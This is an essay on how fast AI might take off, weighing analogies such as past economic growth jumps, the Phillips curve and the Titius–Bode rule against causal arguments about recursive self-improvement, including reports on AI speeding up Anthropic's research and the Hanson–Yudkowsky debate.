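# Analogy and explanation in arguments about how fast AI will take off

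## Takeoff, intelligence explosion and two kinds of argument from history

In debates about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and how smoothly it would run. Some expect months or even days, others expect decades, and some doubt that it will happen. The speed matters in practice. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that if the jumps from one model to the next were larger, society would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of middling models, and a leading developer could more easily pull away from a rival only a few months behind.

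Nobody has seen a takeoff, so people on both sides of the debate look for something in the past that resembles one. They cite the industrial revolution, the steady shrinking of transistors, the evolution of the human brain, the slow spread of electricity and the nuclear chain reaction. Some of these comparisons identify a cause that would also operate in AI, while others show only that two curves have a similar shape.

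### Good's argument

The idea that AI itself could drive a takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

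Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). That forecast failed, but the failure doesn't refute his argument, which is only about what happens once such a machine exists.

Ord notes that Good only implied that the process repeats. The first system designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than the one before. This is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research better. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Newspapers often use it more narrowly. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for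 instance, it means an AI system designing and developing its successor with no human involvement. The broad sense is more useful for questions about speed, because AI can change the pace of research long before it does all the research.

An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. Recursive self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose that one AI system designs a successor 10% better than itself, that the successor manages only a 5% improvement on the next, then 2.5%, halving each time forever. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, just as Good said, but the total gain is only about 21%. So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Whether there is an explosion depends on how much improvement each round yields and how long it takes, neither of which follows from Good's premises. Eliezer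 Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, later recast the question as one about the growth rate from "cognitive reinvestment", that is, from using intelligence to improve intelligence.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Two kinds of growth come up constantly in this debate. Under *exponential* growth, a quantity doubles in a fixed time, like money earning a constant rate of interest. Under *hyperbolic* growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the fitted curve goes to infinity at a finite date. The table below compares them using invented numbers. Both quantities start at 1 and take twelve months to double for the first time. In the hyperbolic case, each later doubling takes half as long as the previous one.

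| Doubling | Size reached | Exponential: time for this doubling | Exponential: total time | Hyperbolic: time for this doubling | Hyperbolic: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 4 | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3rd | 8 | 12 months | 36 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| 4th | 16 | 12 months | 48 months | 1.5 months | 22.5 months |
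| 5th | 32 | 12 months | 60 months | about 3 weeks | 23.25 months |
| 10th | 1,024 | 12 months | 120 months | about 17 hours | 23.98 months |

Both processes take a year to double the first time, so counting doublings can't distinguish them during that year. The exponential process takes ten years to complete ten doublings, while the hyperbolic one takes just under two. The hyperbolic total never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings are included, because each takes half as long as the one before (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on).

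As far as Ord can tell, no serious forecaster takes the infinity literally. People who use hyperbolic models expect them to stop matching reality before the date when the curve becomes infinite, because of some limit whose effect was too small to notice earlier. They claim only that the curve could fit well for a while, and even a short period may cover an enormous range of capability. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date, so an intelligence explosion need not be hyperbolic.

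The strength of a claim about takeoff depends heavily on the choice of growth curve. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, observes that if machine intelligence doubled every two years, which is already fast, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He contrasts this with a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years, and he thinks one of the two is highly likely.

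The word "accelerating" can describe both exponential and hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth adds more units in each period (one, then two, then four), but its percentage rate stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises too. Two people can therefore agree that AI progress is "accelerating" while one means growth at a steady percentage rate and the other means a curve that is about to become nearly vertical.

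### Reasoning from known cases

An argument by analogy uses a case people understand, the *source*, to draw conclusions about one they don't, the *target*. In a dispute over takeoff, the target is AI. In *Analogical Reasoning*, the psychologists Gentner and Smith (2012) give the example of explaining an electric circuit as a plumbing system. Plumbing is the source (which they also call the base), the circuit is the target, and the learner uses what is true of pipes to predict what will happen in wires. Water and electricity have little in common as substances, but the analogy holds because, as Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy*, "the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements".

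People use analogies that fall well short of that demanding standard, which is fine if the analogy is only meant to suggest an idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes this use from offering an analogy as justification for a conclusion. For example, a comparison with chain reactions can suggest that AI progress might run away, and that idea is worth investigating. But someone who argues that AI progress will run away because chain reactions do is making a much stronger claim, and needs to explain what in AI corresponds to the neutrons.

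Forecasters often reason from many past cases at once, and their vocabulary for doing so comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He once helped write a high school curriculum on judgment and decision making. The team members, including an expert on curricula, estimated that they would finish in about two years. Moments later, Kahneman asked the expert how comparable teams had fared. In the account quoted in *Major projects* (2013), the expert answered that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He ranked their own team slightly below average. According to a retelling in *The outside view*, the team delivered its textbook after eight years, and nobody ever used it.

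The team made its first estimate from the *inside view*, by thinking through the work ahead. The expert's answer came from the *outside view*, which forecasts a case from the record of similar cases without modelling its details. The *reference class* is the set of past cases treated as similar, here other curriculum teams. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) concluded that people tend to see their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that the inside view makes them too optimistic because it ties the forecast to a plan. Planners have since turned the outside view into a formal method called reference class forecasting, which the American Planning Association endorsed in 2005. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes an early use of it on a tram line in Edinburgh.

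The curriculum case was an easy one for the outside view, so its lesson may not carry straight over to AI as a reason to distrust anyone who reasons from a model of how AI research works. The expert knew of a fair number of teams doing much the same job, and whatever had delayed them (unexpected snags, people losing interest) was likely to delay this team too. He didn't have to know what the causes of delay were, as long as he was right that they were still operating.

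There is no agreed reference class for AI. Someone who groups it with the great jumps in world economic growth has two or three cases and will expect another jump. Someone who groups it with new technologies in general has hundreds of cases, and many of those technologies spread slowly. A third person might say that the relevant class is forecasts of imminent superhuman machines, in which case Good's prediction counts against the next such forecast. The historical record alone doesn't show which class is right. Anyone defending a choice has to say what makes the cases alike in the respect that matters, which requires an argument about causes.

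### Two arguments for the same conclusion

Consider two people who both expect AI to bring a sharp increase in the pace of progress.

The first kind of argument is that growth has jumped before, so it will jump again. The world economy grew far faster after the spread of farming than before it, and faster again after the industrial revolution. A third jump would fit the pattern, and AI looks like a natural cause for it. This is an outside view with a very small reference class, and it includes no claim about how AI works. It is right only if the earlier jumps had something in common that is still operating and will operate through AI. If farming and industry raised growth for unrelated reasons, two past jumps are weak evidence for a third. The record also concerns economic output, whereas a takeoff is a change in what AI systems can do, and one could happen without the other, at least for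 a time.

The second person says that research makes better researchers, so research will speed up. This is Good's argument with less extreme premises, since it does not require a machine that beats everyone at everything. Its strength depends on facts about AI research, not on whether the industrial revolution happened. AI systems must be able to do the part of the work that holds progress back. If progress is limited by computing power for experiments, faster thinking will mostly lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run. The argument also depends on how long it takes to get from one system to its successor, and on whether researchers improve fast enough to keep ahead of harder problems.

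Thorstad presses the last of these. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it: the easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. He sees no reason to expect AI research to escape the same decline. A believer in fast takeoff can answer that better AI systems make for better AI researchers, whereas new drugs don't make chemists better at research, so the drug figures come from a process without this feedback loop. Thorstad grants that artificial researchers may have cognitive advantages over human ones but holds that diminishing returns would still set in. The disagreement is therefore about how fast the problems get harder and how fast AI gets better at solving them, and both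 rates are hard to measure.

The first argument is much harder to test. The pattern of past jumps doesn't include a reason why growth jumped, so we can't use it to work out what would happen to the third jump if governments capped the computing power available for AI experiments. A defender of the second argument has to say what the cap would do, and could turn out to be wrong.

People who expect a fast takeoff and people who doubt it both use analogies and causal explanations. "Past technologies spread gradually, so AI will too" is an analogy with the same form as the argument from past jumps, and it has the same gaps. "Experiments take computing power, so faster researchers will be left waiting" is a causal claim, which can be checked in the same way as the claim it opposes.

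### Why the question is live in late 2026

For most of the sixty years since Good wrote, recursive self-improvement was hypothetical. Now AI developers say that a weak form of it is under way. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its progress. Its rival OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

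The most detailed outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Both figures are uncertain. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

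People dispute whether the speed-up will compound. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, argues that it could do so extremely rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She allows for the fishing problem. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, she argues, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace, and she infers that it must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers perhaps tenfold. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers had become so productive would also buy them more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, which is separate from the power used for experiments. Once Tadepalli counts the extra power for experiments, AI's share of the acceleration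 drops below half. If he is right, the loop from better AI to faster research is weaker than a doubling of pace suggests, and further acceleration would depend heavily on how much more computing power Anthropic can buy.

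## Five tests that separate an explanatory law from a descriptive analogy

A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle back up won't stop the storm. The link between reading and storm is a *descriptive regularity*, a pattern in past data that leaves its cause open. The physics of air pressure and weather contains *explanatory laws*, relations between causes and effects that let us work out what would happen if the causes changed. Both can support a forecast, but the difference between them matters when someone intervenes or conditions change.

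Most arguments about takeoff start from a pattern, and it is often unclear whether a law explains it. Five tests help to determine whether one does. They draw on philosophers' work on analogy and causation, and on the work of economists who saw a reliable statistical relation stop holding.

1. *Cause*: Does the argument name the process behind the pattern, with evidence that the process is also present in the target?
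2. *Intervention*: Can its defenders work out what would happen if someone altered that process?
3. *Other evidence*: Does it predict facts that nobody used in fitting it, or rely on quantities that people measured independently?
4. *Forecast*: Does it beat a simple rival on new data?
5. *Limits*: Can its defenders say when it will stop holding?

An argument can pass some of these and fail others.

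### Which similarities count

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill later wrote that each resemblance makes the conclusion a little more probable, unless we know the resemblance is irrelevant. On that view, we judge an analogy by counting the similarities and setting the differences against them.

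Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logic as "has the same length as" among line segments: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

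In her 1966 book on models and analogies in science, the British philosopher Mary Hesse listed the features of the source in one column and those of the target in another. Similarities run across the page between the columns, and causal relations run down the page within each column. Reid's analogy has many similarities but lacks the causal relations, because he had no account of how a moon or a spinning axis leads to life.

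Hesse set three requirements for a good analogical argument. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally linked to the property we want to infer, and the same kind of link must be possible in the target. Finally, the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that link. For instance, physicists once made good progress by treating heat as a flowing fluid, but the theory of fluid flow assumes that none of the fluid disappears. The analogy no longer held once they discovered that heat is not conserved.

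Her requirements are probably too strict. The plumbing model of an electric circuit works whether or not pipes look like wires, because pressure and voltage obey equations of the same form. Her causal requirement would also have ruled out Benjamin Franklin's famous analogy between lightning and electricity. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal also attracts laboratory electricity, so he predicted, correctly, that it would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause linking this property to the other twelve.

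But Franklin ended his argument with the words "Let the experiment be made." The similarities between lightning and electricity gave him a reason to run the experiment, whose result then persuaded other people. Nobody can run an AI takeoff in advance, so someone with a list of similarities between AI and the industrial revolution is in the position Franklin was in before the experiment.

### From shared structure to a shared process

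Psychologists have studied how people decide which facts to carry over in an analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) used the comparison between an atom and the solar system. People who hear it infer that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, as the sun is heavier than the planets, but they don't infer that the nucleus is hotter or yellow. Unlike temperature, mass belongs to a set of interlocking facts about attraction, distance and orbits. For example, if the sun's pull weakened, the planets would move farther away, and if a planet outweighed the sun, the sun would circle the planet.

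Gentner called this preference for interlocking facts *systematicity*. When two things share attributes but no relations, as when a sunflower looks like the sun, she called the match "mere appearance". Such a match can explain very little. Two growth curves that bend upwards in the same way may match only in appearance if nobody can say what connects the quantities behind them.

A well-connected analogy can still mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so by analogy simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen and resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the ancient planet was more likely to have supported it. A similarity can count against the conclusion, so we have to know how it affects the conclusion before we count it in the analogy's favor. Gentner's theory describes how people interpret an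 analogy. She treated whether they should accept it as a separate question.

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, addresses that further question with his articulation model. In the source, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature we want to project onto the target (*prior association*). There must also be no known obstacle to the same connection holding in the target (*potential for generalization*). In his standard example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge the analogy, we list everything the proof about rectangles uses and check whether any of it is missing in three dimensions.

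The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that a sound analogical inference rests on a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the *fact of analogy*. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, grow until they merged with the bright part. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sunrise in the same way, so he inferred that the moon has mountains, and he used simple geometry to estimate that the highest rose four miles. Norton points out that Galileo didn't need the Earth for this argument, because he could have used a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. His conclusion depended on the moon's moving dark patches being shadows and on sunlight travelling in straight lines there too.

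Norton also discusses analogies that failed. Sound waves need air and water waves need water, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves need a medium too, which they called the ether. They had a real cause in the source, sound's dependence on air, but no evidence that light depends on anything similar, and the ether did poorly once Einstein introduced relativity. The Cause test therefore requires both a named process in the source and evidence of that process in the target.

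Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts that no universal scheme exists but objects that Norton's account covers only some analogies, because the fact that would cover both cases is often what we are trying to find out. In the takeoff debate, the two sides disagree about whether AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough to run away, so neither can take the answer as a premise. The Cause test checks for a shared process, following Norton, but allows for incomplete evidence, following Bartha, so an argument that establishes half of the process in AI earns partial credit. Yudkowsky distinguishes surface from deep reasoning in much the same way.

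### Trends and the conditions behind them

Some arguments about takeoff compare AI with nothing else and simply extend a line on a graph. Karl Popper's work shows why this is risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his distinction between conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Scientists mostly make conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because they know the laws of motion and know that the relevant conditions will persist. The solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, while human society is none of these things.

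Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints a passage from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* in which he uses a broken thread as an example of causal explanation. The law is that threads of a certain kind break under more than one pound, and the condition is that somebody hung two pounds on this one. We need both to explain the break. A statement of a trend contains neither a law nor a condition. It describes what happened over some period, and the trend will continue only as long as the conditions behind it do. Popper mentions Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which we should hardly expect to survive in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought that anyone relying on a trend should keep trying "to imagine conditions under which the trend in question would disappear". The Limits test applies this advice. If a trend in AI capability depends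 on growing spending on computing power, its defenders should be able to say what happens to the trend when spending levels off.

No one will ever have a complete list of the conditions a trend depends on. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, notes that even when we know some of them, we can't be certain we have considered them all, and so can't say how long the trend will last. Passing the Limits test therefore means naming the main conditions, and people who pass it can still be surprised by one they missed.

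Popper went further, holding that every event in human history is unique and that unconditional prediction of history is therefore impossible in principle. Forecasters of takeoff don't have to refute him, because they can make conditional forecasts, such as that capability will reach a given level by a given date if computing power and research effort keep growing at their present rates. Most careful forecasts already have this form, although people often leave out the condition when they repeat them.

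James Woodward, an American philosopher of science, gave the idea of changing a cause its fullest treatment in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He defines an *intervention* on X as a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Pushing a barometer's needle is an intervention on the reading, and it doesn't affect whether a storm comes, so the reading does not cause the storm. For Woodward, a generalisation explains something if it continues to hold under at least some interventions, even if it fails under others. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it. Adding weight stretches it further by the amount this rule implies, until the spring is overloaded and permanently deforms. The rule still explains the stretching up to that point.

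This standard is less strict than that of Popper, who wanted universal laws, so it suits subjects like economics and AI research, where such laws are rare. It also allows for degrees of explanation, since a relation that holds under many kinds of intervention explains more than one that holds under a few. The Intervention test is Woodward's idea phrased as a question, and his spring example shows how a relation can pass the test and still hold only within limits.

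### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of unemployment and wages in Britain from 1861 to 1957. Wages rose quickly in years of low unemployment and rose slowly or fell in years of high unemployment. He fitted a curve to the figures up to 1913 and found that the figures for 1948 to 1957 lay close to it, so the relation had lasted longer than most in economics.

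Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States, with price inflation in place of wages, and described it as a menu of choices. They estimated that a government could have stable prices with 5 to 6% unemployment, or 3% unemployment with prices rising by 4 to 5% a year. They warned that the curve might shift, but many readers remembered only the menu. For most of the 1960s the country seemed to be moving along the curve. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to more than 5%. The relation then broke down, and in 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%, a combination that was not on the curve.

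Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that this would happen, and they had a cause in mind. When prices rise faster than workers expected, their wages buy less than they had bargained for, labour becomes cheap, and firms hire more people. Once workers come to expect the inflation, they ask for higher wages and the effect disappears. In symbols, with *π* for inflation, *πᵉ* for expected inflation, *u* for unemployment and *u\** for the rate at which inflation holds steady:

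π = πᵉ − b(u − u\*)

Suppose *b* is 1, *u\** is 5%, and people expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's. Last year's was 2%. A government that pushes unemployment down to 4% and holds it there gets 3% inflation in the first year. People then expect 3%, so inflation rises to 4% in the second year and 5% in the third. The old curve appears only while expectations are constant. Expectations were mostly constant in the nineteenth-century period Phillips studied, since Britain was on the gold standard and prices fell about as often as they rose.

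Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now called the *Lucas critique*, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). The numbers in an economic model reflect how people make decisions, which depends partly on policy. A government that uses the model to choose a new policy may therefore change the numbers the model treats as fixed. The Phillips curve passed the Forecast test for decades but failed the Intervention test as soon as governments tried to exploit it.

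In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the papers that cited Lucas and found very little evidence that the effect he described had spoiled actual estimates. Many statistical relations survive a change of policy. The critique gives us a reason to ask what a relation depends on, but it doesn't prove that every trend will break.

### The Titius–Bode rule and the discovery of Neptune

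A rule about the planets shows how impressive a purely descriptive pattern can look. The German astronomer Johann Titius published it in 1766, and Johann Bode made it famous a few years later. It gives a planet's average distance from the sun as

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

in astronomical units, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun. Venus has n = 0, the Earth has n = 1, and so on outwards. For Mercury one leaves out the second term.

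| Body | n | Distance by the rule | Actual distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

When Titius wrote, astronomers knew of six planets. He fitted them using two constants, a doubling, an exception for Mercury and an empty place at n = 3, so a good fit was no great achievement. The rule's match with later discoveries was more striking. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2 units, where the rule gives 19.6. A group of astronomers then organised a search for the missing planet between Mars and Jupiter, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres by chance, while compiling a star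 catalogue, at almost exactly the right distance.

An astronomer in 1801 should have compared the rule with a simpler guess, such as that each planet is a fixed number of times farther out than the last. This guess puts a missing planet between Mars and Jupiter at 2.8 AU, the same as the rule, so Ceres is not evidence for one over the other. For Uranus, the average ratio from Mercury to Saturn (counting the gap) gives 16.4 AU, well short of the true 19.2, and the rule is much closer. If we update the ratio to include Uranus, the guess puts Neptune at 33.5 AU, which is 11% too far, while the rule is 29% too far. So on new data the rule did clearly better than the guess once, equally well once and clearly worse once, and its followers had no way of knowing in advance that it would do worse on Neptune.

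They also had no idea why the planets should be spaced like this. Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine gave a partial answer in *Fitting Selected Random Planetary Systems to Titius–Bode Laws* (1998). They generated random planetary systems by computer and discarded those in which neighbouring planets were too close together to be stable. The remaining systems fitted rules of this type about as well as the real solar system does. Crowded planets don't last, and the distances of those that remain from their star increase by a fairly constant ratio. This explains a rough regularity, but not the 0.4, the 0.3 or the exact doubling.

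Astronomers found Neptune by a different method. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed measurably from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and used Newton's mechanics to calculate where that planet must be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle pointed the Berlin telescope at the position Le Verrier had sent him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

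The Titius–Bode rule played a part in this success. The calculation had too many unknowns, so both men began by assuming the rule's distance of about 38 astronomical units. Le Verrier later revised his figure to about 36, which was still far too large. He got the direction right because Newton's mechanics ties distance, mass and pull together, so his errors partly cancelled. His planet was too far away but also about twice as heavy as Neptune, so it pulled on Uranus much as Neptune did. The timing of the disturbance also indicated the direction, because Neptune's pull sped Uranus up until it overtook Neptune around 1822, then slowed it down.

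The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce thought the discovery was largely a happy accident, and he had a point. Le Verrier's planet would have taken about 217 years to orbit the sun, while Neptune takes 165, so the two were close together for only a few decades. Le Verrier's argument still had advantages over the rule. Its cause was explicit, and anyone could calculate how a heavier or nearer planet would have changed the path of Uranus. The law of gravity had also already worked for moons, comets and falling bodies.

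Engineers rely on similar support when they use the Reynolds analogy, another of Norton's examples. Hot gas flowing through a cooler pipe loses momentum to the walls through friction, and also loses heat to them. Osborne Reynolds proposed in the nineteenth century that the same process carries both. If so, the friction factor *f* and the Stanton number *St*, which measures the rate of heat transfer, should satisfy *f*/8 = *St*. Friction is easy to measure from the drop in pressure and heat transfer is hard to measure, so engineers use one to predict the other. They have checked that the relation holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow. The Other evidence test requires this kind of support, from outside the data that suggested the pattern. The test is also partly based on Popper, who wrote that a proposed law must be tested against new instances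 before scientists take it seriously.

Even in Newton's mechanics, nothing indicates where the theory stops being accurate. In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and inferred another unseen planet close to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades for the planet, which does not exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that the discrepancy came from Newton's law of gravity itself. A theory can therefore do very well on four of the tests even if its users discover its limits only when its predictions fail.

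### When descriptive rules forecast better

Forecasters have good reason to use trend lines, because a causal story doesn't always predict better. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from an 18-year cycle long before anyone had a theory of gravity. Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983) compared leading economic models of exchange rates with the forecast that the rate would stay where it was. The models did no better, even when given the true future values of the variables that were supposed to drive the rate. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian's *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001) tested modern versions of the curve that take account of expectations. Over the preceding fifteen years, none of them had beaten the assumption that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the last. Wright's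 law, which links falling technology costs to cumulative production, also has a respectable forecasting record, although people still argue about what causes it.

A causal model can forecast worse than a simple trend because every part of the model has to be roughly right, and its inputs need forecasts of their own. A trend already reflects the combined effect of all the causes at work, including those nobody has identified, so extending it accounts for them as long as the mix stays the same. The Forecast test is therefore separate from the Cause test and compares a causal model's predictions with a simple benchmark, such as "same as last year." If the model does worse than the benchmark, there is little reason to trust its forecasts.

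Explanation and accuracy are separate merits. Lucas thought the models he criticised were well designed for short-term forecasting, but that their success at it was no evidence of their value for judging a new policy. A model could forecast next quarter's inflation correctly and still be quite wrong about what would happen if the government changed course.

Explanation matters most when conditions change, and a takeoff would change them a good deal. Nearly all the trends people use to forecast AI come from years in which human researchers did most of the work. Even with a long and accurate trend, we need an explanation of what produced it to predict what happens when people no longer do the research. That explanation may be wrong, as the ether was. It deserves more weight than the trend only if there is evidence that the process it describes has begun in AI and someone has measured its strength.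 Until then, the trend is usually the safer forecast, at least over the next year or two.

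## Hunting, farming, industry and the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998), an economist at George Mason University, divided human history into a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls *growth modes*. He found that the economy grew more than a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before. If the pattern continues, the next mode will double the world economy every few weeks.

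Ten years later Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff in a long exchange of blog posts, later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.) Much of the exchange was about whether we can learn anything about AI from a pattern like Hanson's, and what to rely on if we can't.

### How Hanson built the modes

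Nobody kept accounts of world output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, which made total output roughly population times a nearly constant income. Hanson replaced the oldest entries in De Long's series with newer population estimates based on genetics. The resulting series had 54 data points from two million BC to 2000.

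The simplest curve he fitted to them is a sum of exponentials. At first the slowest term makes up nearly all of the total. A faster term starts out tiny, overtakes it, and then sets the growth rate of the whole. A plain sum switches between terms rather abruptly, though, and the industrial revolution was gradual. The version Hanson prefers therefore combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* like this:

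C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With *a* = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the changeover sharper, and an *a* close to 0 makes it very slow. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. The best fit had *a* = 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and labour, and *a* = 0.094 for the switch to industry, which complemented farming. The table gives the results from his May 2000 revision.

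| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings within the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 (about 480-fold) | about 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 (about 190-fold) | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 (about 590-fold) | about 144 times |

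The brain row measures the size of the largest animal brains rather than output. Fossils suggest that this size doubled every 34 million years or so after animals became common. Hanson included it as the growth that came before humans, while conceding that it is not directly comparable. The industry row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years and a date of 2020, although world output was doubling every 15 years or so when he wrote and industry is much older than 2020. The difference arises because the changeover in his fitted curve is so slow that industry's contribution passes farming's only in 2020, and until then growth is a blend of farming's slow rate and industry's fast one.

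### The next mode

To turn the table into a forecast, Hanson assumed that the next jump would speed up growth about as much as the earlier ones did. The calculation has three steps.

1. Divide each doubling time by the one after it. This gives the speed-ups in the last column: 152, 246 and 144.
2. Treat these as three draws from a distribution that doesn't change over time, so that each is a sample of what the next speed-up might be.
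3. Divide industry's doubling time, 6.3 years or about 329 weeks, by each of them. The next doubling time comes out at 2.2, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's own figures, from unrounded inputs, are 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

Hanson dated the jump in the same way. If industry lasts for 7.6 doublings after 2020, as farming did after it became dominant, it will end 48 years later, around 2068. The 8.9 doublings of hunting give about 2076, and the 16 of animal brains about 2121. But when he counted all the growth that industry had caused so far, farming and hunting gave 1976 and 1996, both already past. He trusted his estimates of timing less than those of growth rates.

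The agreement between the three doubling times is much less impressive given the data behind them. The hunting mode's doubling time depends largely on two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. These imply 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one every 220,000 years, almost exactly the doubling time in the table. The evidence for both estimates is thin. If the same growth took a tenth as long and started around 200,000 BC, hunting's doubling time would fall to about 22,000 years. Its speed-up over animal brains would then rise to about 1,500, and farming's speed-up over hunting would fall to about 25. With these figures, the same three steps give a next doubling time between a day and a half and three months.

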